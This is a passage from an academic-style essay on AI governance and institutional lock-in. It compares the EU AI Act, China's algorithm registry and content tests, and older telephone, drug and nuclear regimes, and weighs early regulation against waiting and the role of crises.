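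But the duties also fall on different companies. The high-risk rules affect thousands of European manufacturers, banks and employers, whereas the model rules affect a small number of developers, and most of the largest are American. European legislators who wanted to help local business had a good reason to postpone the high-risk rules and keep the model rules, regardless of what anyone had already invested. A proposal to weaken the model rules for Mistral's benefit would be a useful test of the two explanations.

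### Do the rules spread?

The legal scholar Anu Bradford uses the term "Brussels effect" for the spread of EU rules to the rest of the world. Companies that want to sell in Europe may find it cheapest to follow EU rules everywhere, and other governments may then copy them. If this happened with AI, the EU would find it harder to reverse course, because foreign laws and companies' products would depend on its rules.

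Companies' behaviour gives this claim some support. A developer usually writes one safety framework for all its markets. More than 180 organisations have signed another EU code, on labelling AI-made content. A company that has to put hidden marks in images for European users may find it simpler to mark every image it generates.

Governments outside the EU have been more cautious about adopting its approach. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, places extra duties on "high-impact" AI, much as the EU's does, but its maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000. A Canadian bill on high-impact systems died in January 2025 when the parliamentary session ended. Japan's 2025 law has no penalties, and Britain has not introduced a comparable bill. California adopted the Biden order's training-compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations instead of the EU's 10²⁵, although its requirement that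 developers publish a safety framework resembles one in the European code.

Foreign imitation has so far done little to constrain the EU, which could postpone the high-risk duties without upsetting a large group of countries with matching laws. In November 2026 the EU was considering a global AI agreement after the American midterm elections, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). A treaty would make the rules harder to reverse, but the interest in one also suggests that officials do not expect the rules to spread far enough on their own.

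### The five questions

No rival design came close to replacing the product-safety template in 2021. In 2023, self-regulation for model developers and Parliament's independent AI Office were both serious alternatives. Self-regulation probably came closer to being adopted, since its supporters were only a few votes short.

The old product laws, with their standards committees, testing firms and experienced manufacturers, would be the hardest to replace. The model rules are becoming harder to replace as companies and the AI Office adapt to each other, while the high-risk duties would still be easy to replace.

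The deadlock that produced the 1985 method has ended, because most product rules no longer need every government's consent. The method is still in use, but it also still makes trade easier, so its survival is not clear evidence of lock-in. It is too early to tell whether the rules for AI models are locked in, because the worry about powerful models persists and most of the politicians who wrote the rules are still in place.

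The Act has changed a great deal without being repealed. Legislators layered new powers onto the AI Office and displaced the Act's direct rules for machinery. The 10²⁵ FLOP threshold is exposed to drift. In 2023 it covered GPT-4 and perhaps one or two other models, but it will cover a growing number of ordinary models unless the Commission raises it.

The EU's limited legal powers explain why it chose product-safety law as its template at least as well as habit does, and the interests of European industry explain much of what legislators chose to delay. Earlier choices better explain why legislators waited for standards bodies that had missed two deadlines, and why a law about AI agents still depends on when a product reaches the market.

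## China: an internet regulator takes charge of AI

China based its AI regulation on its controls over what people read and watch online, whereas the EU adapted its product law. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which supervises online content, wrote the country's first binding rules on algorithms in 2021 and reused tools from them in its later AI rules. Chinese chatbot developers now face far more mandatory testing before release than American ones, but much of the testing concerns what a chatbot says about politics and society.

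### How the CAC got the job

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) grew out of the Communist Party's propaganda system. According to DigiChina's *Behind the Facade of China’s Cyber Super-Regulator* (2022), the State Council, China's cabinet, set up the CAC's predecessor in 2011 to clean up the internet. In 2014 the council reorganised the office and put it in charge of online content. The office also began to serve a party group on cybersecurity chaired by Xi Jinping. Since 2018 the party has listed the CAC directly under its Central Committee, so the CAC's leaders hold both party and government titles.

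The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) was not an obvious choice to regulate AI. The Lowy Institute reports that it struggled at first to rein in agencies with more resources, such as the Ministry of Public Security. When the State Council issued a national AI plan in 2017, the Ministry of Science and Technology took the lead and the CAC had only a marginal role, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a US think tank.

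The CAC's opportunity to regulate AI came from Toutiao, a news app that used an algorithm to choose stories for each reader. Sheehan (2024), in *Tracing the Roots of China’s AI Regulations*, dates the app's conflict with the party to December 2016, when its founder said it did not need an editor-in-chief. Until then, the party could always hold a person responsible for promoting a story. The party's newspaper attacked the app, and in April 2018 the CAC made app stores block downloads for three weeks.

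In 2019 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) asked an industry alliance to study recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, and it issued two hurried rules that touched on them. In December 2020 the Central Committee listed both subjects among the internet problems that needed legislation. Sheehan credits the CAC, which had made itself the natural regulator for both, with getting them onto that list.

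The CAC was gaining power in other areas too. In July 2021 it opened a security review of the ride-hailing company DiDi, two days after DiDi had raised $4.4 billion in New York. It proposed a rule requiring such reviews before some foreign listings only after it had opened this one.

### Three rules and one registry

The rule on recommendation algorithms took effect in March 2022 and does not contain the term "artificial intelligence". It requires platforms to adjust their lists of popular topics to suit official values and to let users switch recommendations off. It also protects delivery riders. Less than a year before the CAC published its draft, a magazine described how delivery apps' algorithms pushed riders to run red lights, and the article caused a public outcry. Advisers who worked on the rule told Sheehan that this was why it covered riders.

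Companies influenced the second rule, which covers synthetic media. Officials were talking about "deepfakes" when the technology company Tencent proposed the milder term "deep synthesis" in a May 2020 report. The Central Committee still used "deepfakes" that December, but the CAC's draft of January 2022 adopted Tencent's term and defined it broadly enough to include AI-written text. Tencent's milder term may therefore have led to a wider rule. The CAC and two ministries signed the rule on 25 November 2022, five days before ChatGPT came out.

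Both rules rely on the algorithm registry, which the first one created. China has long required people to file basic facts with the government about things like construction projects and published books. Under the first rule, companies had to register algorithms with "public opinion properties" or the capacity for "social mobilization" within ten business days of putting them into operation, and submit a security self-assessment. The CAC had used almost the same phrases in a 2018 document on security assessments for internet services, which was probably the model for the self-assessment.

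Sheehan (2023), in *China’s AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, calls the registry "regulatory scaffolding" because officials can use it again in each new rule:

| Rule | Final text | What it reused | What it added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | December 2021 | Probably the 2018 security assessment | Algorithm registry, users' right to switch off recommendations |
| Synthetic media | November 2022 | Registry, self-assessment, a 2019 duty to label deepfakes | Watermarks, registration of companies that supply the technology |
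| Generative AI | July 2023 | Filing and assessment duties from both earlier rules | Duties on training data |
| Labelling | March 2025 | Labels from the synthetic media rule | Detailed rules for visible labels and hidden metadata |

The generative AI rule changed the most during drafting. In April 2023 the CAC proposed that developers ensure the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of their training data, which was practically impossible for a model trained on millions of web pages. Scholars objected publicly, and companies such as Baidu lobbied quietly. The final version in July was much milder.

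The final text did not change the registration process, but officials began to accept a filing only once they were satisfied that the model was safe enough. A record-keeping system thus came to work much like a licensing system. This is conversion, and it resembles how FDA officials in the 1950s used a safety law to judge whether drugs worked.

In October 2023 a Chinese standards body proposed tests requiring that less than 4% of each training dataset be objectionable and that more than 90% of a model's answers to sensitive prompts be acceptable. The draft also limited how often a model could refuse to answer. Sheehan (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI Order Won’t Stymie U.S. Competition with China* that the tests now include thousands of questions and that a model must answer at least 90% of them "correctly".

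### What a content regulator can test

Content checks came easily to the CAC because the party had already decided which subjects were sensitive, so nobody had to work out what counted as a failure. But the checks held companies up at first. Some waited months for approval, and others moved from chatbots to industrial AI.

Officials also learned from the work. In an early meeting with ByteDance, Toutiao's owner, they understood so little about the technology that the company's staff had to explain it with metaphors. Sheehan finds that years of such meetings have given officials a much better understanding and made enforcement more reasonable. The CAC registered 64 generative AI services in 2023 and 238 in 2024.

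In The New York Times' *Move Fast, but Obey the Rules*, Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment says California's law makes companies plan for an AI system that escapes human control or kills many people, while China's rules concentrate more on information and data protection.

The 90% pass mark shows why a content test cannot simply take on this second job. Suppose a model barely passes and gives a forbidden answer one time in ten, at random. Someone who asks ten times will get at least one forbidden answer with probability

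$$1-0.9^{10}\approx 65\%.$$

The Chinese Communist Party can tolerate some political slips by chatbots. As the Carnegie Endowment points out, a chatbot's slip about Taiwan reaches one user, whereas a viral post reaches millions. But an answer that explains how to make a weapon is dangerous even if only one user sees it.

The timing of the checks is also a problem. The CAC checks services that the public will use, so a powerful model that a company runs only for its own researchers could escape review. The EU's rules have a similar weakness because they depend on when a product reaches the market.

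### Attempts to go beyond content

In June 2023 the State Council said it would start preparing a general AI law. Sheehan expected a draft by 2024, because China had regulated the internet the same way, with years of narrow rules followed by a broad cybersecurity law. Instead the government postponed the law while it tried to help Chinese companies catch up with American ones, and kept adjusting its existing rules.

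Work on catastrophic risk developed mostly outside the internet regulator. In July 2024 party leaders called for a system to supervise AI safety, but months passed without a clear sign of a new government institution. Around the turn of 2025, 16 companies made safety commitments much like those from the Seoul summit. A few weeks later a group of experts launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, which describes itself as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, call the launch a pivotal moment but expect the association to face substantial challenges at home.

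*China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that the CAC also widened its own guidance in September, when version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework extended oversight to AI agents and open-source models. A wider scope does not by itself create a test for dangerous capabilities, and the CAC's other work in 2026 stayed close to its original job. It penalised apps for breaking the labelling rules, and in July it released a draft law on cyberbullying that covers abuse carried out with AI (*China releases draft cyberbullying law covering AI-enabled abuse*, AsiaOne, 2026).

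Other agencies were also getting involved in AI oversight. In August the industry ministry said that China had written nearly 200 key AI standards and that several cities were organising ethics reviews (Xinhua's *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (2026)). The minister of state security called for a comprehensive system to control AI risks, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026).

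The general law returned to the agenda in 2026. During the annual legislative session, the justice minister promised to speed up research on AI legislation. On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, an official at the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency, promised to speed up the legislation itself. China still had no national AI law, as Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) noted the next day.

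Wang's plan would cover much more than content. *如何应对人工智能就业替代风险* (周, 2026) reports that it includes safety standards for an AI system's whole life cycle, regulatory "sandboxes" where companies can try out products under supervision, and a push for developers to report safety incidents. The government would also review its AI rules periodically and change those that no longer fit, a form of planned adaptation. Wang mentioned the year's AI security incidents worldwide and called for countries to develop safety standards together, according to *国家发改委：人工智能安全挑战需要各国共同面对* (新浪财经, 2026). None of these reports gives a deadline for the law or names the agency that would enforce it.

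### Can Beijing simply move the job?

China may be layering new tasks on a base that has become hard to replace. The registry fits Arthur's conditions for increasing returns quite well. The CAC had to set it up only once, officials and companies learned how to use it, and each new rule was easier to write because it existed. When the leadership wanted lighter regulation in 2023, officials softened the CAC's draft but kept its registry.

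The other reading is that an agency's position means little when party leaders can reorganise the government whenever they like. The Ministry of Science and Technology led on AI in 2017, the CAC had overtaken it by 2022, and the NDRC was challenging the CAC a year later. The NDRC signed the generative AI rule second, ahead of five other bodies, and the Carnegie Endowment explains that the order of signatures affects budgets and careers. The CAC also has none of the protections that helped American agencies last longer in Lewis's data, such as limits on how many leaders may come from one party.

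The evidence supports the first reading for the tools and the second for the agency's lead. The NDRC gained influence over the CAC's rule but did not take over the registry or the content tests. The CAC may have kept them because of lock-in, or because party leaders are satisfied with how it controls content and have had no reason to move the work.

The general law should be a better test of lock-in. If leaders want serious checks for dangerous capabilities but still run them through a registry built for online content, mainly because everyone already knows how to use it, that would be good evidence of lock-in. A transfer of the registry to another agency that companies barely noticed would be evidence against it.

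Outsiders may never learn why the leaders chose one or the other. DigiChina found in 2022 that the CAC published neither its internal structure nor its budget, and that there were no reports of any meeting of the party commission above it. Sheehan learned about the drafting partly from advisers, had to use the address for public comments to infer which CAC bureau wrote a rule, and could not establish how Tencent's term got into the second rule. The order of signatures is useful evidence of the agencies' rank, but not of what they argued about.

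### The five questions

The Ministry of Science and Technology was a plausible rival to the CAC, but no public record shows that leaders nearly chose it for these rules. A stricter generative AI rule was an option, since the CAC published a draft of one in April 2023. The general law was also planned, though it is unclear who decided to delay it.

The main obstacles to moving AI oversight to a new agency are what officials and companies have learned under the current system and the 302 generative AI services registered by the end of 2024. A new agency could take over the files and much of the staff, so these obstacles are probably smaller than they were for nuclear reactors or the American telephone system.

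The party still wants to control information. This constant cause explains why content checks survive, but not why the government uses an algorithm's power to sway public opinion to decide which AI systems to examine for other dangers. If the general law keeps that trigger, the trigger will be a legacy of the CAC's original job.

The arrangement has changed a great deal without being repealed. Officials converted the registry into something like a licence, and later rules added labelling requirements. The trigger, which is based on influence over public opinion, is also exposed to drift. It suited news feeds and chatbots, but an AI agent that breaks into computers may have no such influence.

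The Carnegie Endowment offers a rival explanation for the timing, in which China tightens control when its technology and economy look strong and loosens it when they look weak. This fits the strict rules of 2021 and 2022 and the softer rule of 2023, when growth had slowed and ChatGPT had shown that China was behind. By 2025 China had strong AI companies but a weak economy, so the theory no longer gave a clear prediction. It also does not explain why both the strict and the softer rules used the same registry.

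## What the cases share and where AI differs

China's algorithm registry is less than five years old, so nobody can yet know whether it will outlast its original purpose. The other AI arrangements are just as new. The table lists the answers to the five questions for the AI arrangements and the three older regimes.

| Case | Was another option close? | What makes switching costly? | Has it outlived its original conditions? | How has it changed without repeal? | Main rival explanation |
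|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone and radio | Yes for radio, less clearly for telephones | Local monopolies, cheap local calls, station licences | Yes for AT&T's monopoly, unclear for radio licensing | Conversion, drift, postponed deadlines | Network economics, radio interference |
| Medicines | No clear rival to FDA review | Companies' regulatory departments, devices cleared by comparison | Yes for the 510(k) route, unclear for drug approval | Conversion of a safety test | Drugs are still dangerous |
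| Nuclear power | Yes for the reactor design, less clearly for the double mandate | Experience with one design, dependence on the liability limit | Yes for light-water reactors | Displacement at the testing stage | Cost and electricity demand |
| Voluntary commitments | Not in 2023; a stricter state bill came close in 2024 | Little so far | Too early to tell | Layering, conversion into state law | Interests of companies and presidents |
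| Safety institutes | No | Testers' tools, staff and access to secrets | Too early to tell | Conversion, layering | Politicians wanted a body without enforcement powers |
| Congress and the states | Yes, several designs | Little until a federal law passes | Too early to tell | Not yet; preemption would displace state law | Party control |
| European Union | Not in 2021, but yes for the model rules in 2023 | Standards bodies, testing firms, manufacturers | Unclear | Layering, displacement | Limited legal powers, industry's interests |
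| China | No documented near miss | What officials and companies have learned | Unclear | Conversion of a registry into something like a licence | The party still wants to control information |

Lock-in is clearest in particular parts of the older regimes. AT&T's monopoly, the 510(k) route and the light-water reactor all persisted after the reason for choosing them had gone. Drug approval and radio licensing still meet an obvious need, so their long survival is weaker evidence of lock-in.

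The people who would lose from a change also differ. In the older regimes many were outside government, such as households that had cheap local phone calls. In the AI cases most are officials, testers and compliance staff, who are fewer and have less to offer a politician. The European Union is an exception, because manufacturers and testing firms had adapted to its product laws long before it wrote rules for AI.

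The eight cases are not independent tests, because the AI cases influenced one another. California took its computing threshold from President Biden's order, for example, and the European code drew on companies' safety frameworks. A feature that appears in several cases may therefore have only one origin.

### What lasts and what changes

Legal categories have lasted well because other rules refer to them and lawyers learn to argue within them. The AI Act has a small example. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* points out that legislators did not adapt the definition of a "serious incident" when they added rules for general-purpose models, so it is still written only for AI systems. The new rules for models rely on it anyway.

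Liability rules last when investors would not proceed without them, as with the Price-Anderson limit on liability for nuclear accidents. Professional methods also last, because people take them from one employer to the next. A drug researcher who has learned to run controlled trials will probably keep running them under a new agency. The British institute's testing software could have a similar effect, though it is too new to count as evidence.

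Names, leaders and executive orders change more easily. Renaming CAISI required almost nothing from the companies whose models it tests. Revoking Biden's order ended a reporting duty, but the numerical threshold it set remained in laws passed elsewhere. To judge how hard a feature is to change, it therefore helps to ask how many people outside the agency would have to redo their work.

Policy can change even when the legal categories stay the same. American broadband has moved back and forth between the same two categories, and net neutrality rules have come and gone as its classification changed. Some methods may also last simply because they work better than the alternatives.

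### Why AI oversight may be easier to change

Schiff (2026) warns in *Future Trends in Global AI Governance* that AI may be so different from earlier technologies that precedent offers little guidance. Three differences should weaken lock-in.

AI changes quickly, so people have less time to build on any one arrangement. *Will AI Produce the Next Great Divergence?* (Nagar and Eaves 2026) cites METR's measurement that the length of software task AI can complete has been doubling every seven months. At that pace, a legislature that reviewed its rules every two years would face models able to complete software tasks almost eleven times as long as at the previous review. Schiff notes that generative AI largely blindsided European policymakers in late 2022, but that they still made significant changes to the AI Act quickly.

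Fast technical change can also make a rule useless while it remains in force. In 1992 Congress passed the Audio Home Recording Act to deal with home taping. Winter and Bullock (2026) write in *Radical Optionality* that personal computers made it mostly obsolete almost at once. Fast technical change is therefore a stronger reason to expect AI rules to drift than to expect governments to replace them.

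The bodies that oversee AI are young. CAISI will turn five in November 2028, the month of a presidential election. Carpenter and Lewis found that agencies are most likely to be closed at about that age. CAISI has had little time to acquire defenders, although the House Science Committee's unanimous vote to put it into law suggests it has some.

Partisan swings add to the risk, as Lewis's data on agency closures showed. This risk should weaken if Congress passes a law, because the party in power can change executive policy more easily than statutes. Political pressure can also cross borders. The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (2026) reports that commentators saw the Trump administration's influence behind the European Commission's decision to revise the AI Act.

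### Why it may be harder to change

Only a few companies can afford to build the most capable models, and Schiff finds that large technology companies appear to have consolidated their power. A small group can organise more easily than a large one, because each member gains enough from a favourable rule to pay for lobbying. But the companies do not always want the same rules. Anthropic supported California's SB 53 while industry groups opposed it, and Meta refused to sign the European code that most of its rivals accepted.

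Callander (2025), in *Regulating AI*, argues that the first firms to succeed in a market are also the first to gain political influence. If a newcomer arrives with a better technical approach, the leaders can lobby for standards that favour their own. Newcomers know this, so they have a reason to imitate the leaders instead of exploring other approaches. The technology itself can therefore become locked in, even if the leaders' approach was never the best one.

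In Callander's account, an industry's political power depends on how many votes it can deliver, where its voters live, how much money it has and how much the public sympathises with it. The leading AI developers have money. Cryptocurrency companies became the largest political contributors in the 2024 American elections, which suggests that a young industry can quickly turn high market values into influence. AT&T, by contrast, eventually had millions of households with a reason to take its side. AI companies may gain such allies as more people and businesses depend on their products.

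Governments also rely on the companies' knowledge. Schiff points out that large developers can pay for the best experts and know things outsiders do not, such as how they trained their models. Callander cites work with H. Li showing that regulators struggle to learn what firms know about possible harms, and that more competition makes this harder. The Atomic Energy Commission at least employed many of the people who understood reactors. An AI regulator that learns mainly from developers may come to see their way of testing as the only practical one.

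Rapid change and partisan swings mostly threaten particular rules and offices, while AI companies' money and knowledge affect who writes the replacements. AI oversight could therefore change often yet keep favouring the same companies.

### Has there been a critical juncture?

Collier and Munck summarise their standard as "no legacy, no critical juncture". By that standard, nobody can yet say whether AI oversight reached a critical juncture in 2023, when companies made their first promises at the White House, or in 2026, when Congress took up the FRONTIER Act.

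Scholars disagree about how long they have to wait before judging whether something was a critical juncture. In 2017 Sidney Tarrow argued that the attacks of September 2001 had triggered one in American law. Kenneth Roberts made a similar claim about Latin America's market reforms of the 1980s and 1990s, but Taylor Boas and Robert Kaufman replied that it was still too early to judge. If two or three decades can be too short, three years is certainly too short to judge AI oversight.

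A new institution often provokes a reaction, and then a reaction to the reaction. A scholar who stops watching too soon may mistake one of these steps for the final result. Timothy Scully warns that impatient researchers will find "false positives", according to Orfeo Fioretos's 2023 review of Collier and Munck's later book.

A little arithmetic shows why early survival says so little. Collier and Munck mention an argument by the sociologist Stanley Lieberson that even a high chance of continuing at each step gives a low chance of continuing through many steps. Suppose one arrangement always has a 5% chance of ending in any year. Another starts with the same 5% chance, but people build on it, so the chance halves every five years. Their chances of lasting twenty years are

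$$0.95^{20}\approx 36\%\quad\text{and}\quad 0.95^5\times 0.975^5\times 0.9875^5\times 0.99375^5\approx 62\%.$$

Over the first five years, however, both have the same 77% chance of surviving, so whether they survive that long cannot show which one is becoming locked in. In the meantime, researchers can look for other evidence, such as companies that have rebuilt their testing around a rule and now defend it.

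A legacy may also be unstable. Collier and Munck give the example of Argentina, where conflict over the legacy of Peronism produced decades of instability with a recognisable structure. American AI policy could develop similarly, with each new president reversing the last one's orders while the same companies and agencies stayed in place. Historians might later call that pattern the legacy, even though no single policy lasted.

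Most scholars reserve the term "critical juncture" for large changes, but some who work on path dependence think small ones can also qualify, as Collier and Munck explain in their 2022 book. If small changes can qualify, the most important decision in AI oversight may be about a definition or a reporting channel that few people noticed.

Nagar and Eaves write that AI "will certainly present another critical juncture" because it affects many sectors in different ways, it moves faster than law, access to it is very unequal, and governments disagree about what it is. They expect these differences to make countries' institutions diverge, and compare AI to the Black Death, which strengthened workers in Western Europe while serfdom grew stronger in Eastern Europe.

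Nagar and Eaves may turn out to be right, but they use "critical juncture" for the shock itself, which Collier and Munck separate from the institutional change that may follow. The four reasons Nagar and Eaves give support a prediction that countries will diverge, but are not evidence that any choice already made will last. Historians could identify the effects of the Black Death only because they had centuries of later history to examine.

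In 2021 Stix and Matthijs Maas made the more limited argument that time to shape AI policy was running out, because ways of describing the problem and the interests of those involved would become fixed. Since then, governments have changed the names and purposes of their institutes and proposed opposite rules on state powers. American law, at least, has stayed open to change for longer than that warning might suggest.

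### The dilemma of control

In 1980 David Collingridge, who worked on technology policy at the University of Aston, described a problem now named after him. While a technology is new, society can change it fairly easily but does not know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, people and businesses depend on the technology, so changing it is slow and expensive.

Shen (2026), in *AI Law Competition and Collingridge Dilemma's Policy Dimension*, argues that AI makes the Collingridge dilemma worse. Developers release new versions quickly, and nobody can easily see how a model reaches its answers, which makes harm harder to predict. Companies also use the same models in many sectors, and a failure in one sector can spread to others, which makes control harder once people depend on the models.

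The Collingridge dilemma describes a tendency, and control over a technology need not weaken as knowledge of its harms grows. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, find that researchers cite Collingridge far more than they engage with his work. *Social Control of Technological Risks* divides the ability to control a risk into technical competence, administrative capacity, legal authority and political support. A government can hire experts before it knows which harm they will face, so some kinds of control can grow along with knowledge.

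### Acting early

Callander presents regulation as a race in which policymakers learn about harms mostly by watching people use the technology, while that use makes the industry richer and more influential. On this argument, the industry may be strong enough to stop the right rule by the time policymakers know what it is, so better information may come too late to be of much use.

The Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before deployment* adds a reason to regulate early that is specific to AI. A capable system that acts in the real world meets situations its testers never saw and may change over time, so its original safety tests become less relevant. The group therefore wants governments to step in before developers build potentially dangerous systems.

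One objection to early rules is that they may address the wrong danger. Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser, writing in The Regulatory Review, recall that officials in the early days of steam trains worried that passengers would suffocate at more than 20 miles an hour, but neglected exploding boilers. Early rules could also favour today's methods, a risk The National Law Review lists among the unknowns that call for caution.

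Callander partly avoids this objection because the main proposals require little technical foresight. Congress could give oversight of AI to an independent agency, or decide in advance which existing agency is responsible, so companies cannot shop for the friendliest one. It could also keep the richest parts of the industry separate from the parts that employ many people and have public sympathy. The history of nuclear regulation suggests that the choice of agency matters, though an agency created early can still come under the influence of the companies it oversees.

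### Waiting

Dean Ball, a lead writer of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, thinks superintelligence is likely within twenty years but opposes most early regulation. In a September 2025 interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin, Ball said that "regulation invites path dependency". Nobody yet knows whether AI companies will resemble utilities selling a standard product or a monopoly like Standard Oil, so rules written for one future could bring about a worse one. Strict rules on open models might protect the public from misuse but might also leave a few companies with too much power.

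The Dispatch compares waiting to a real option, the finance term for the right to make an investment later without having to make it now. Such an option is most valuable when the future is uncertain and the investor will soon know more.

Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser answer that waiting to regulate also shapes society, much like letting a factory pollute and cleaning up later. Callander's race is a more specific objection, since the option to regulate later loses value if the government's power to use it is shrinking. Companies and customers can lock in a technology even if no regulator acts.

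Waiting to regulate also differs from forbidding others to regulate. Leicht, in *A Moving Target*, distrusts early precautionary rules but also rejects the sweeping moratorium on AI regulation that Congress considered, because governments might need to act urgently at any point. Ball opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024 but did not wait for certainty before supporting SB 53 in 2025, after new models showed stronger reasoning. Ball favours measures that would be useful in many possible futures.

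### Acting without settling the question

Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser think the choice between acting and waiting is false because it assumes a government has only one chance to regulate, when it can change rules as it learns. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026) recommends regularly revising rules for new technologies by default, and Harvard JOLT Digest suggests that flexible laws would make legislators more willing to act, since they would not have to guess which path AI will take. But expiry dates have a mixed record of forcing real reconsideration, and Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser admit that institutions tend to prefer stability.

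A simple model shows what is at stake. Suppose that the right rule is worth 100 to the public, the wrong rule costs 40, and a government that acts now has an even chance of choosing either. If it waits three years, it will know the right rule, but the delay reduces the rule's value to 80, and the government has only a probability *p* of still being able to pass it. If it acts now and chooses wrongly, it has a probability *q* of switching to the right rule after three years. The result is then worth 60, because the wrong rule has done some harm in the meantime. The expected values are

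$$\text{wait}=80p,\qquad \text{act and revise}=\tfrac12(100)+\tfrac12\bigl[60q-40(1-q)\bigr]=30+50q.$$

If the government is as likely to correct a mistaken rule later as it is to pass a new one, acting now is better unless both are certain, in which case acting and waiting are equally good. But suppose it has a 60% chance of passing a new rule in three years. Waiting is then worth 48, and acting now is better only if the chance of correcting a mistake is above 36%. These numbers are invented, but the comparison shows where Ball and Callander disagree. Ball thinks people adapt to a bad rule and make it hard to replace, while Callander thinks companies without a rule grow strong enough to block one.

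Freitas-Groff's study of referendums offers some evidence for Ball's side, because states were more likely to later adopt a policy that had narrowly failed than to end one that had narrowly passed. But the study counts revised policies as having survived, and revision is what supporters of adaptive rules want.

Winter and Bullock avoid much of this problem by separating the ability to regulate from the decision to do so. They want governments to hire experts, protect whistleblowers and require companies to report risks, but to leave heavier rules until the need is clear. Building this capacity takes years, so a government that starts only when the danger is obvious will probably be too late. They consider the cost small compared with what is at stake, even if the money for a given measure has a 95% chance of being wasted.

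Libertarians may fear that an agency with new powers will look for reasons to use them. Bullock (2026) compares this to giving the government a hammer and hoping that it does not imagine nails, and concedes that nobody can rule out abuse. People who think the danger is already clear object instead that preparation is no substitute for limits. Winter and Bullock reply that these critics should still support preparation because it is better than the status quo. That is fair as long as preparation does not become an excuse for postponing limits, but CAISI's small budget shows that governments do not always take preparation very seriously either.

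Stix and Maas propose using "incompletely theorised agreements", an idea from constitutional law in which people settle a practical question without resolving the principles behind it. For example, someone worried about fraud and someone worried about human extinction could both support rules against AI-generated disinformation. Ball supported SB 53 alongside people far more worried about AI escaping human control, which looks much like such an agreement.

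Stix and Maas acknowledge weaknesses in these agreements. The agreements may break down when circumstances change, because nobody has worked out where the common ground ends. A quick compromise may also cut off a debate that would have led to a better policy. If the parties agree only on a phrase such as "responsible AI", they have not agreed to do anything. The approach is therefore most useful for specific duties that a legislature can later revise.

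### Crises as openings

All these positions assume that choices become harder to change with time, but a crisis can make them easier to change again. Chatham House, a British think tank, argues that binding international rules for AI have stalled and that a major disruption will probably be needed to restart them. The 1986 Chernobyl disaster, for instance, led to nuclear safety conventions that Cold War tensions had blocked.

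Chatham House compares three crises to find out when this works. The 2008 financial crisis hit all the major economies at once, and central banks and finance ministries already had the staff and powers to respond. Governments then created stricter banking rules and a stronger international board to monitor the system. The 2017 WannaCry cyberattack infected more than 200,000 computers in a day and disrupted British hospitals. It led Britain to centralise its response to such attacks but changed little internationally, because no institution had the authority or a plan ready.

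Covid-19 did far more damage than either, but governments blamed one another, many people distrusted the experts, and the World Health Organization could not enforce its advice. Few lasting international arrangements resulted. The severity of a crisis is therefore a poor guide to how much will change. Agreement about its cause seems to matter more, as do institutions that are ready to act.

The AI incidents of 2026 resemble WannaCry more than the financial crisis. They were technical and fairly limited, and much of the response went through existing channels. The European Commission used powers it already had, and CAISI kept its testing work. The White House did create a new task force, but no binding international agreement followed.

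A crisis can begin without an accident. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that the expectation of very advanced AI could by itself cause a sudden break in society, as people organise for or against it. The recent overhaul of American nuclear regulation also came without an accident, so governments may reopen AI policy because of jobs or elections before any model causes a disaster.

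Even in a crisis, earlier choices would affect the outcome. Chatham House finds that crises speed up the use of existing legal powers and forums but rarely create them from nothing. After 2008, many poorer countries had to live with financial rules they had little part in writing. Countries without an AI testing body could be in the same position after a serious AI accident.
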